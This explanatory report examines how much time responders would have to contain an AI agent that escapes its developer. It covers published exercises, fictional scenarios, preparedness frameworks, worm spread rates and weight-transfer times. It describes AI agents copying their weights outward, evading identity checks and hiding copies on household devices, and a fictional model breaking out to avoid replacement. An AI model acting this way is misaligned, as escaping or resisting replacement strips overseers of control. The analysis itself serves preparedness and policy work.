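# How much time would there be to stop an out-of-control AI agent? The response windows claimed in scenarios and exercises

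## What is a response window, and what has to happen inside it?

A response window is the time between the first detection of an AI agent acting without authorisation and the point at which the agent has spread so widely that no single shutdown would remove it. Its length limits what responders can do. In a few hours they can use only the tools and powers they already hold, while in several weeks they can also consult one another, go to court and correct their mistakes.

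This kind of planning is new. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to time-sensitive threats from AI. One of its three scenarios was loss of control over an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise built around ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Anyone who writes such a scenario has to make assumptions about how fast the agent spreads and how soon anyone notices. A claim that responders would have "only hours" can rest on either assumption.

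### Agents, weights and compute

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent asked to repair a faulty program might open the files, run the code, read the error message, edit a line and try again, for hours, with nobody checking each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the AI model.

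The model itself is a file of numbers, called the model weights, which the developer sets by training. Whoever holds the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and a copy works as well as the original. The hardware is harder to get, because large models need a lot of compute, meaning computing power and above all specialised chips. Developers train their most advanced models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, as Bengio and colleagues report, but running a finished model takes far fewer. An agent that obtained its own weights would need only a small fraction of the chips its developer owns. One obvious source is cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet and can suspend a customer's account.

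An out-of-control agent is one that acts beyond what its developer or operator authorised, wherever it runs. Suppose a company tells an agent to test the security of one website, and the agent goes on to break into another firm's server. The agent is out of control and may be doing real damage. But if its model is still running in the developer's data centre, the developer can stop the agent by stopping the model. Programs that the agent left on the other firm's server may keep running, but they cannot plan anything new without the model.

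An escaped agent is an out-of-control agent that runs on computers its developer cannot switch off. To escape, it has to move its weights to those computers or find another model to run on, such as one whose weights anyone can download. Somebody else then has to find the computers.

In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete some key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required to use cloud computing. They also cited a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights.

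### Two clocks

The agent's clock starts at its first unauthorised action. To escape, the agent then needs access to machines outside its developer's reach, perhaps through a stolen password or a software flaw. It also needs enough compute on those machines to run the model, and it has to copy itself there. The order can vary. For example, an agent might rent the chips first and move the weights afterwards. A single provider or owner can still switch off one outside copy. The clock stops at entrenchment, when the agent has enough separate copies or resources that no single shutdown removes it.

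In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls the stretch just before that point the "self-exfiltration window". This is an urgent phase in which a highly capable system already operates independently but still depends on computers and networks that responders can identify. His definition describes the phase as narrow but doesn't give its length in hours or days.

The responders' clock starts at the same moment, although no responder knows it yet. First comes the detection delay, which lasts until somebody notices something wrong. This might be the developer, a cloud provider or the security team of a company under attack, and the problem may look to them like an ordinary break-in.

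The next step is attribution, which means working out who or what is behind the activity, including whether it is an AI agent and whose. How much of this responders need to know depends on what they plan to do. A cloud provider can suspend an account that is attacking other customers without knowing that an AI agent controls it. A government choosing between a diplomatic protest, a military response and a shutdown of data centres needs to know more about who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND Corporation exercise in which attribution to AI agents came about one game week after the opening briefing, and participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed.

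Then someone has to decide whether the incident is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. So responders who know what is happening may still lose time arguing about whether it is bad enough. Finally, engineers have to carry out the response by revoking passwords, suspending accounts, disconnecting machines or shutting down a facility.

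Execution here ends with containment, which stops the agent from acting or spreading further without necessarily removing every copy. Gruetzemacher treats removing the threat as a separate, later job because an agent could survive containment and return. In his hypothetical example, an agent that expects containment splits its weights across many people's household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors news reports and reassembles the agent when it finds that restrictions are ending. If responders lift containment before they have dealt with such leftovers, he argues, they are roughly back where they started.

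### The condition for success

Let T be the time from the agent's first unauthorised action to entrenchment. Let D, A, G and X be the times that responders spend on detection, attribution, decision and execution. If the four steps follow one another, responders succeed when

D + A + G + X < T

Subtracting D from both sides gives

A + G + X < T − D

The right-hand side, T − D, is the response window. Everything that responders do after noticing the agent has to fit inside it.

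Suppose that T is 72 hours. The window is 12 hours if detection takes 60 hours and 66 hours if detection takes 6, even though the agent is equally fast in both cases. If attribution then takes 24 hours, the decision 12 and execution 6, the responders need 42 hours. They finish with 24 hours to spare if detection took 6 hours, but 30 hours too late if it took 60.

A window of 12 hours can also arise from an agent that really is fast. The figures below are invented for illustration.

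| Case | T (hours) | D (hours) | Response window (hours) | Most that faster detection could add (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower agent, late detection | 72 | 60 | 12 | 60 |
| Slower agent, early detection | 72 | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Fast agent, early detection | 14 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The top and bottom rows have the same window but call for different remedies. In the top row, better monitoring could lengthen the window by up to 60 hours, and the 42 hours of work would then fit comfortably. In the bottom row, even instant detection would leave only 14 hours, so responders would have to spend less time on attribution, decision and execution, or put obstacles in the agent's way that make T longer.

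The window can also be negative. If D exceeds T, the agent is entrenched before anyone notices it, and a simple shutdown is no longer possible, however quickly people respond. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

The formula simplifies real incidents. The steps can overlap, which makes the total less than the sum of D, A, G and X. For example, a provider may suspend accounts while investigators are still arguing about who is behind them. T can also change during the response. Suspending half of the agent's machines may not end the incident, but it slows the copying and leaves more time for the rest of the work. It may also alert the agent, and Gruetzemacher stresses that an adversarial system would adapt to the response.

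The most awkward difficulty is that responders do not know T during the incident. They may find out when the first unauthorised action took place only by searching the logs afterwards, and they may never be sure how many copies exist. A planner can set T at 72 hours in a scenario, but a duty officer has to guess it and decide how much to risk on that guess.

### Why the length matters

If the window is hours long, there is a case for automatic measures, or for powers that a legislature or a company's board has authorised in advance, because officials cannot negotiate a new legal power, find a judge and brief their foreign counterparts in an afternoon. If the window lasts days or weeks, they can do all of that, and skipping those steps is much harder to justify. Consultation and court orders catch errors, and responders who act within the hour are more likely to shut down the wrong customer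 or mistake an ordinary criminal intrusion for a runaway AI.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of response, circuit-breakers and escalatory measures. Circuit-breakers are automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast or the systems that rapidly shut down a nuclear reactor. Escalatory measures are steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the danger has passed. He recommends circuit-breakers mainly for accidents, such as a runaway interaction between several AI systems, and escalatory measures for an AI system that works against its human controllers.

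Under this division, an agent in its self-exfiltration window belongs to the adversarial category, so Gruetzemacher's scheme assigns the more deliberate procedure to a case he describes as highly urgent. This is less of a problem for his least drastic measures. Isolating a particular system, or even shutting down a single data centre, requires no coordinated restrictions on wider infrastructure, and a prepared operator could presumably do it quickly. Cutting networks or power does require them, and for the most drastic shutdowns he wants very high confidence that the threat is real, which he concedes responders may not get quickly.

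A short window is therefore a better argument for automating local, reversible measures than for automating national ones, because a false alarm does just as much harm when the window is short. If a cloud provider's system wrongly suspends an account, the customer complains and gets it back, but people may die if an automatic rule wrongly turns off the power. Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for shutdowns on that scale for the same reason.

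The cause of a short window matters as much as its length. A minister who hears that there would be only 12 hours to act should ask how long the agent had been running before anyone noticed. If it had been running for 60 hours, the obvious first step is better monitoring, along with a duty to report suspicious behaviour promptly. Emergency powers would help much less, because officials could use them only in the last sixth of the incident. If it had been running for two hours, better monitoring could add at most two hours to the window, and the case for acting automatically or under standing authority is much stronger.

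### What counts as "loss of control"

The phrase "loss of control" is common in writing on this subject, but authors disagree about what it covers. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They explicitly distinguish these scenarios from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems.

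Others define loss of control more broadly. Somani and colleagues use the term when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study from the Institute for Security and Technology, apply it when a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 has a much broader definition. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note, it includes an AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope, which on a literal reading would cover many ordinary software faults.

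Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the competing definitions and proposed sorting events into three degrees. They use "deviation" for events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded loss of control" for great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict loss of control" for the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

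What a quoted number of hours means depends on how loss of control is defined. Under the Senate bill's wording, loss of control begins with the agent's first unauthorised action, so the time available to respond to it is the whole of T. Under Bengio and colleagues' narrower wording, it begins at about the moment the window closes. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact of an incident and still give very different answers about how long there is to respond to a loss of control. The narrow definition still allows for action after control is lost. Gruetzemacher adopts it and devotes most of his framework to the "extremely costly" cases, in which authorities might have to shut down networks or whole cloud regions to regain control.

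The two clocks apply when a particular agent breaks its limits at a particular time and starts to spread, but not all loss of control happens this way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. A society that slowly hands its decisions to AI systems may never see a first unauthorised action, because people will have authorised every step.

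## How much time do the published scenarios and exercises allow, and whom do they ask to act?

Some published scenarios and exercises about escaped AI agents allow responders a few days, another allows months, and several give no figure. The figures come from scripts, forecasts and proposed deadlines, not from measurements of how fast an agent spreads.

The documents also differ on who should respond. Most exercises cast players as government officials, so the players mostly discuss what governments should do. The written frameworks assign more of the early work to AI developers.

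### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, one week passes between a mysterious attack and the news that AI agents have spread around the world. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like 2025.

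In the first turn, the players learn of a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that run water and power systems. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks in other countries. The players have to recommend a response although nobody knows who is responsible.

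The second turn takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer-controlled machinery worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

The week is the gap between two briefings, not an estimate of how long responders would have. Smith and colleagues don't give a rate of copying, explain where the agents find the compute to run on, or say when the agents first escaped. Agents that can hit vehicles and power systems in several countries at once have probably been spreading for some time, so the response window may have closed before anyone died in Los Angeles, or it may have closed on the sixth day. The script is consistent with either very fast agents or agents that everyone noticed late.

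The players also couldn't have changed the outcome, because RAND wrote both turns in advance. A group that recommended isolating every suspect data centre in the first turn would still have faced worldwide spread in the second. The players recommended actions but never had to carry them out, so the exercise doesn't show how long a shutdown takes either. It tests what officials decide and what they find missing when they try to decide, and Smith and colleagues don't claim more than that. They set out to learn which judgments the players would struggle with and which capabilities and plans they would want.

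#### What the players wanted

The players most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because each suspect called for a different policy. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks, which a government could hardly request while mobilising against China.

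Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, and the players called these "no-regret" responses. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the script, attribution takes about a week, but these measures don't have to wait for it, so A drops out of the formula D + A + G + X < T for them.

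All four groups also wanted to shut down only the infected machines, and all four doubted that the government could do it. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since a command sent over a network may not work on a machine that the attacker already controls. In two of the runs, players raised concerns about the security of such switches and about civil rights.

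Every group thought the United States would need to work with other countries, including China, against a rogue agent. They wanted Washington and Beijing to have set up and used a back channel beforehand, because diplomats would struggle to create one during the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, in which case officials would need another way to talk to China and to each other.

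In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They put their hopes in preparation, such as backup systems for finance, food and health care.

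#### Officials who needed companies

Nobody in the exercise played an AI developer or a cloud provider. The players had to advise the president, so they understandably listed things the US government should be able to do. A group that included the security chief of a large cloud provider might have first proposed suspending accounts. The scenario also begins with deaths and widespread disruption, probably well past the point when a developer could have stopped the agents by switching off its own computers. It therefore skips the stage when companies would have the most to do.

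Even so, the players repeatedly found that the government would need help from companies. To shut down the machines, it would have to work with the firms that build, sell and operate them, many of which are abroad. It would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the agents were doing. Many players noted that most people with the expertise to analyse an AI model work in the private sector. These observations are more persuasive because the players' roles gave them reason to look to the government first.

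By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 places across the four runs went to current or former government officials, seven of them principals, and the other 33 went to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one run had government experience, but another run had only one official among its 12 players. The results record what informed people thought of in two hours, and are weaker evidence of how a real Principals Committee would perform.

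### Exercises without a published clock

The Institute for Security and Technology set its exercises at a frontier AI laboratory, much closer to the start of an incident. It held the first on 8 April 2025 in Washington, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. The players represented US bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, as well as foreign actors including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at the laboratory. Later they learned of weaknesses in infrastructure, signs of foreign interference, and the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work).

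The institute described the scenario as "time-sensitive" and wrote that the players had to work out their responses in real time, but its account doesn't give the time of the first unauthorised action, a rate of spread or a deadline for stopping the system. The second exercise followed in June 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes both exercises as using a time-sensitive scenario at a frontier laboratory, but it doesn't give the amount of time the players had either.

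"Time-sensitive" is a common phrase in this field. In 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* applied it to a whole class of AI threats, with an approach drawn from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. The phrase implies that delay is harmful, but a planner can't tell from it whether to keep staff on duty overnight or schedule a meeting for later in the week.

The institute concluded from the April exercise that current crisis response models may not be equipped for the speed of AI-driven threats. Without a stated timeline, a reader cannot tell how fast the players needed to respond or by how much they fell short. The exercises better support the more modest finding that policymakers knew little about loss of control and its consequences. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain that the institute ran the exercises to test this suspicion, which the results confirmed. Peter Huang,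 a participant in April, remarked that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, which is a problem however long the response window is.

The Institute for Security and Technology's own researchers expect loss of control to emerge gradually and are less worried about a sudden crisis. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that the most dangerous case is one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. Their scale of warning levels runs from 0 to 5, and her co-author Ritika Verma places the important change between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, people can still intervene and correct the system. At Level 4, the system may be hiding what it does and working against safety measures, and in Verma's words "you're racing against it." In August 2026, the institute placed that summer's incidents at Level 2.

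This view is compatible with a time-sensitive exercise, because a gradual process may end in a rush. But if warning signs build up over months before that rush, responders gain most by acting on the early signs, and a faster emergency committee would help only at the end.

The most recent exercises concern criminals misusing AI, not an escaped agent. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with downloadable weights and few safeguards, which removed the influence governments had over the first developer.

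These sessions show where officials lose time, but not how fast an agent spreads. The players had no agreed thresholds, so they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. The European officials lost time in G, the formula's term for the time needed to make a decision. Agreeing on thresholds in advance would shorten G however fast the threat moved.

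### Written scenarios: from days to months

Scenario writers have to date events, so they are more specific about time. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives governments months to act, but they still fail to remove the agents. The story is a variant of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project.

In Ånestrand's version, the first model able to copy itself across the cloud without human help appears in early 2026. About six months later, anyone can download a sufficiently capable model. Some people run it carelessly, and others release copies deliberately, often with cryptocurrency to pay for the copies' first computers. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue AIs, his term for self-replicating systems that operate without human oversight. A stronger model, Agent-2, then leaks and replaces most of them. The number reaches about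 a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year.

These numbers imply fairly slow growth. Going from 100,000 in November to a million in April takes a little over three doublings in five months, or one every six or seven weeks. Even starting from a single copy in June 2026, the population would have needed to double only about every nine days to reach 100,000 by November. The fastest computer worms spread far more quickly. The numbers are estimates, which Ånestrand supports with his own forecasts.

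The governments in the story can't remove every agent, and lack of time has little to do with it. There are too many copies on too many computers, and removing them all would mean shutting down most of the world's data centres, which would cost too much. So officials go after the most harmful agents first and start building systems to monitor who uses large amounts of compute. The agents also have human backers. About 70 per cent of the agents exist to earn money. They spend most of it on more compute, but most also send some to the people and companies that launched them. Another 20 per cent are cyberwarfare agents that began with state resources. Some countries welcome the agents as extra workers.

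Ånestrand is also pessimistic about cloud providers. In the scenario, one provider notices several accounts buying a lot of compute with cryptocurrency and running very large workloads, and realises early that the customer may be an AI. But the provider expects the authorities to confiscate the model without compensation, so somebody at the company copies the weights and sells access on the dark web. Governments later require strict identity checks on customers, but many agents get past the checks by hacking, or by paying or deceiving people to help.

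The provider's behaviour is invented, but it shows a weakness in any plan that relies on companies to report what they find. Detecting the agent doesn't bring in the responders unless the person who notices it also wants to stop it. A law that punishes the discoverer could mean that the government is never told.

By the definition of entrenchment used here, the response window in this scenario closes soon after the weights become public, because thousands of people can then start their own copies and no single company can switch them all off. Officials can use the later months to limit the damage, but not to prevent entrenchment. A better opportunity to act comes before the release, when one developer holds the only copy. The scenario is therefore a weak guide to the escape of a single agent from a single laboratory, where the developer or a cloud provider might still find the first outside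 copy and shut it down.

The story includes such an escape. In October 2027 Agent-4, the most advanced model of the fictional company OpenBrain, learns that the company plans to replace it with a safer system. It breaks out and copies itself across other infrastructure. The United States and China respond by building a superintelligent AI together and introducing secure hardware that keeps rogue AIs from getting compute. The crisis ends with a negotiated settlement in late 2027 or early 2028, by which time governments have taken over the response from the company.

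While preparing this story, Ånestrand compared four earlier works of fiction in *What if Agent 4 breaks out*. He did not try to judge which was most plausible. They allow very different amounts of time:

- In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy exploits a flaw in the Linux operating system to compromise a billion devices. It eliminates humanity within a month of its arrival.
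- In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, the company Google DeepMind announces on 26 December that its most advanced AI has escaped. The AI telephones the US president at New Year with demands.
- In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI escapes without anyone noticing and releases engineered pathogens in June 2026. It defeats the remaining human resistance by the end of the year.
- In *AI and Leviathan*, several weak agents leak onto the internet and behave like intelligent malware. Governments rush to take control of compute and telecommunications, but the agents are only one cause of disruption among many.

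Detection matters as much as speed in these stories. In the first and third, the escape goes largely undetected, and by the time people resist, the AI has already prepared for them. This leaves no useful response window, even though one takeover lasts weeks and the other many months. In the DeepMind story, the escape is public at once, and the company says it will turn its efforts to disabling and securing the AI. The White House sets up a defence programme about a week later. Of the four stories, this one most clearly shows a developer acting first.

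As Ånestrand points out, the shortest timelines also depend on strong assumptions about how quickly an AI can improve itself and act in the physical world. Clippy obtains massive compute and trains itself into a far more powerful system while on the run, and most of the events in its month depend on that compute. *AI and Leviathan* assumes that shortages of data and compute delay superintelligence, and its escaped agents have much less effect.

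### Short windows in the preparedness frameworks

Gruetzemacher's "self-exfiltration window" comes closest to naming the period in which a quick response could still work, but he cites no measurement that would show how long it lasts.

He derives the term from a grid that plots how capable a hostile system is against how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. The window is the corner for a highly capable system that is not yet entrenched. If the system becomes deeply entrenched, it turns into what he calls a rogue AI, which prepares for attempts to contain it and may control money or physical assets. A "nuisance rogue" resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to pose a serious problem. A swarm consists of many modestly capable agents on cloud servers and household devices, which together are hard to eradicate. Ånestrand's 100,000 rogue AIs would count as a swarm.

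The grid explains why the window matters even without a number. As a system becomes more entrenched, the measures needed to contain it become more destructive, and more senior people have to approve them. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes:

- Class 0 measures go no further than disrupting a single data centre, and in some cases a developer can take them without outside help.
- Class 1 measures include shutting down cloud regions or parts of networks, and may require an international response.
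- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, and need the highest level of political authorisation.

He doubts that responders would move smoothly from the first class to the second. He argues that an incident that outgrows one data centre would probably involve many copies or many cooperating agents, so shutting down just two or three centres is unlikely to be enough. If he is right, responsibility could pass abruptly from a company's engineers to a national government, which would start with the harder problem if it had waited to be called in. Class 1 measures also work only if the agent depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and a sophisticated agent might have moved to consumer devices by then.

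Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He concedes that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions and be very hard to detect in time. Without an estimate of the detection delay, nobody can calculate how much of the window would be left. His accidental scenarios cover an even wider range of speeds, from a rapid failure that spreads from one AI system to another, like a flash crash in a financial market, to a "slow capture" in which people lose control over years by depending more and more on AI.

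Somani and colleagues ask developers to act first. In the summary of their RAND study, they recommend that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, set clear rules for escalating an incident and hold regular training exercises. They don't specify in the summary how fast "rapid" is. They give governments more of the preparatory work. Governments would agree with developers on criteria for detecting loss of control, track compute, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who raise the alarm.

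This division of labour makes sense when the first evidence is inside a developer's systems. According to the study, detection currently relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by the developer afterwards. The division is less convincing for models that anyone can download, because their developers may be unable to see how people use them. Somani and colleagues acknowledge that such models are harder to monitor.

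Stix and colleagues put more weight on limiting what an agent can do before anything goes wrong. Their Loss of Control Playbook considers where people will use an AI system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. Whoever deploys the system should give it only the permissions its task requires. An agent without access to the internet or payment accounts would have to overcome more obstacles to escape, which would lengthen T and give responders more time. The playbook also calls for close monitoring and for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

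The playbook doesn't turn any of this into a number of hours. Stix and colleagues charted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both scales run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units. Persistence measures difficulty rather than duration, so an event could be easy to stop and still leave only minutes to do it. Stix and colleagues also found that the two definitions of loss of control with the broadest consensus behind them, from the *International AI Safety Report* and the European Union's code of practice, differ in their expected timelines.

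### Figures in hours

Some proposals use a number of hours to determine when people should report or what they should do next, not to estimate how long an agent would take to become entrenched.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers of frontier AI should notify a government agency "immediately and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident". The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if it thought this appropriate, and could later investigate the cause and require stronger security. The proposal defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's case that its system is safe for national security, and many such events would involve no escape.

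The 24 hours begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline puts no limit on the detection delay. A company that finds a three-week-old breach on Monday morning and reports it that evening has complied. The deadline would also be too long for a fast agent. If the response window were 12 hours and the company took all 24 to report, the government would hear 12 hours after the window had closed. The word "immediately" therefore matters, as does the company's freedom to begin containment before it contacts anyone.

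The post *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* sets out a longer timetable. Accountable officials make the decisions that technical expertise can't settle, and experts advise them on the evidence and its limits. Between hours 48 and 72, communication with the public becomes part of containment, partly because employees may already be talking about what happened. This timing is plausible for how long an organisation can keep an incident secret, but it doesn't show how soon an agent would become entrenched, which might happen on the first afternoon or not for a month.

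China's planners also treat the response as a job for the state. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee published a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the guide in September 2025.

The table sets out the time that each document allows, the basis for it and the people expected to act.

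| Document | Time allowed | Basis | Who is expected to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | One week between the attack and confirmation that agents have spread worldwide | Script | US government, with help from companies and China |
| Institute for Security and Technology, exercises of April and June 2025 | "Time-sensitive"; no published clock | No figure | US agencies and foreign governments in the April exercise |
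| Shamir and colleagues | No window; the scenario concerns misuse | No figure | National cabinets, relying on the developer for information |
| Ånestrand | Months, without full removal | The author's forecasts | Governments, with help from AI companies |
| *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, on four stories | From days to many months; two escapes go largely undetected | Fiction | Developer first in one story; governments in others |
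| Gruetzemacher | A "narrow" window of unstated length | Definition | Developers for the smallest incidents, governments for larger ones |
| Somani and colleagues | "Rapid" containment; no figure in the summary | No figure | Developers contain; governments prepare and coordinate |
| Stix and colleagues | No window; ranks events by severity and persistence | No figure | Policymakers and organisations that deploy AI |
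| *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* | 24 hours to notify the government | Proposed legal deadline | Developer reports; government may coordinate containment |
| *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* | 72 hours of response steps | Planning timetable | Accountable officials, with expert advice |

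## How fast could an AI agent copy itself from machine to machine?

The strongest evidence that a response window could be very short comes from computer worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without human help. The fastest on record is Slammer, which appeared in January 2003. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. Slammer reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), a preliminary analysis, put the number of infected machines at 75,000 or more.

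If Slammer had kept up its early pace, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. It took longer because after about three minutes it was sending so much traffic that parts of the internet ran out of bandwidth. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled about every 37 minutes, a pace CAIDA calls "leisurely", and still infected more than 359,000 machines in a day.

Slammer spread too fast for any committee to meet in time. Faster detection would hardly have helped, since even instant detection would have left people only ten minutes to act.

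The WannaCry worm left people several hours to respond. It encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom, so its victims noticed it quickly. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, beginning on 12 May 2017. NHS England, which runs the English health service, declared a major incident at 4 pm that day. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the worm.

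According to ITPro's *What is WannaCry?*, the researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a web address in the worm's code and registered it. WannaCry looked up this address before encrypting a machine, and stopped if it got an answer. Hutchins did not know this when he registered the address, according to The Open University's *What was the attack?*, which dates the discovery to 13 May. So the most important step in the response happened by accident, within about a day of the outbreak and without a government order. It would be unwise to plan on an escaped AI agent having a similar switch.

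### How long it takes to move a model

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and could run on any server with the flaw it exploited. A frontier model's weights may take up a terabyte or more, over two billion times as much data, and running them requires specialised chips. A worm can also send itself to thousands of addresses without waiting for replies, while an agent that moves its weights has to complete a long transfer to each machine.

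The minimum transfer time is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 gigabits per second, it takes about 13 minutes.

Models vary a lot in size. The largest one copied between machines in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) was about 119 gigabytes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) mentions estimates that some frontier models have more than 5 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes.

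| Size of the weights | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

These times assume that the agent has the whole connection to itself. On a household line that uploads at 20 megabits per second, even the 119-gigabyte model would take about 13 hours. But the machines that can run large models are mostly in data centres, where fast connections are normal. Because of transfer time, a large model couldn't spread as fast as Slammer did, but the response window could still be only hours long.

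An agent based on a publicly available model may not need to send the file, because each new machine can download it from a public website. In some runs by Air and colleagues, the agent decided to do this without the researchers suggesting it.

### Weights, small programs and stolen access

An agent can also spread without moving any weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that consist of a few text files and a freely available program, and that call a model running elsewhere, often on an AI company's servers. Copying such an agent only requires copying the text files, which takes a fraction of a second, so these agents could spread about as fast as a worm.

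Copies that all used one account would also stop as soon as the company hosting their model closed it, however many machines they had reached. If they used stolen accounts at several companies, each company would have to find and close the ones on its own service, but that would still be much easier than cleaning a thousand machines.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), that gets around this weakness by installing an openly available model on any infected machine with a suitable graphics chip. Copies on weaker machines, such as household devices, send their queries to that model, so most copies can stay small. No AI company can shut the worm down by closing an account.

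An agent can also gain access to other machines without copying itself to them. Passwords are only a few bytes long, and an agent that collects them might get into hundreds of companies' machines in an afternoon while its model stays in the developer's data centre. The affected machines could be as widespread as those in a worm outbreak, but there would still be only one agent, which the developer could switch off. The victims would then have to change their passwords, because anyone else who had obtained them could still use them.

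A report that an agent has "spread to 1,000 machines" could mean several things. If the machines hold the model's weights and have the chips to run them, responders face up to 1,000 independent agents. If the machines hold only small programs, or the agent merely has their passwords, one phone call to the right company might be enough to stop the agent.

### Ten doublings

If every copy makes further copies at a steady rate, the number of copies after time t is

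N = 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. Ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024, so the time needed to reach a thousand copies is about ten times d.

| Doubling time | Time to 1,000 copies | Time to 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |

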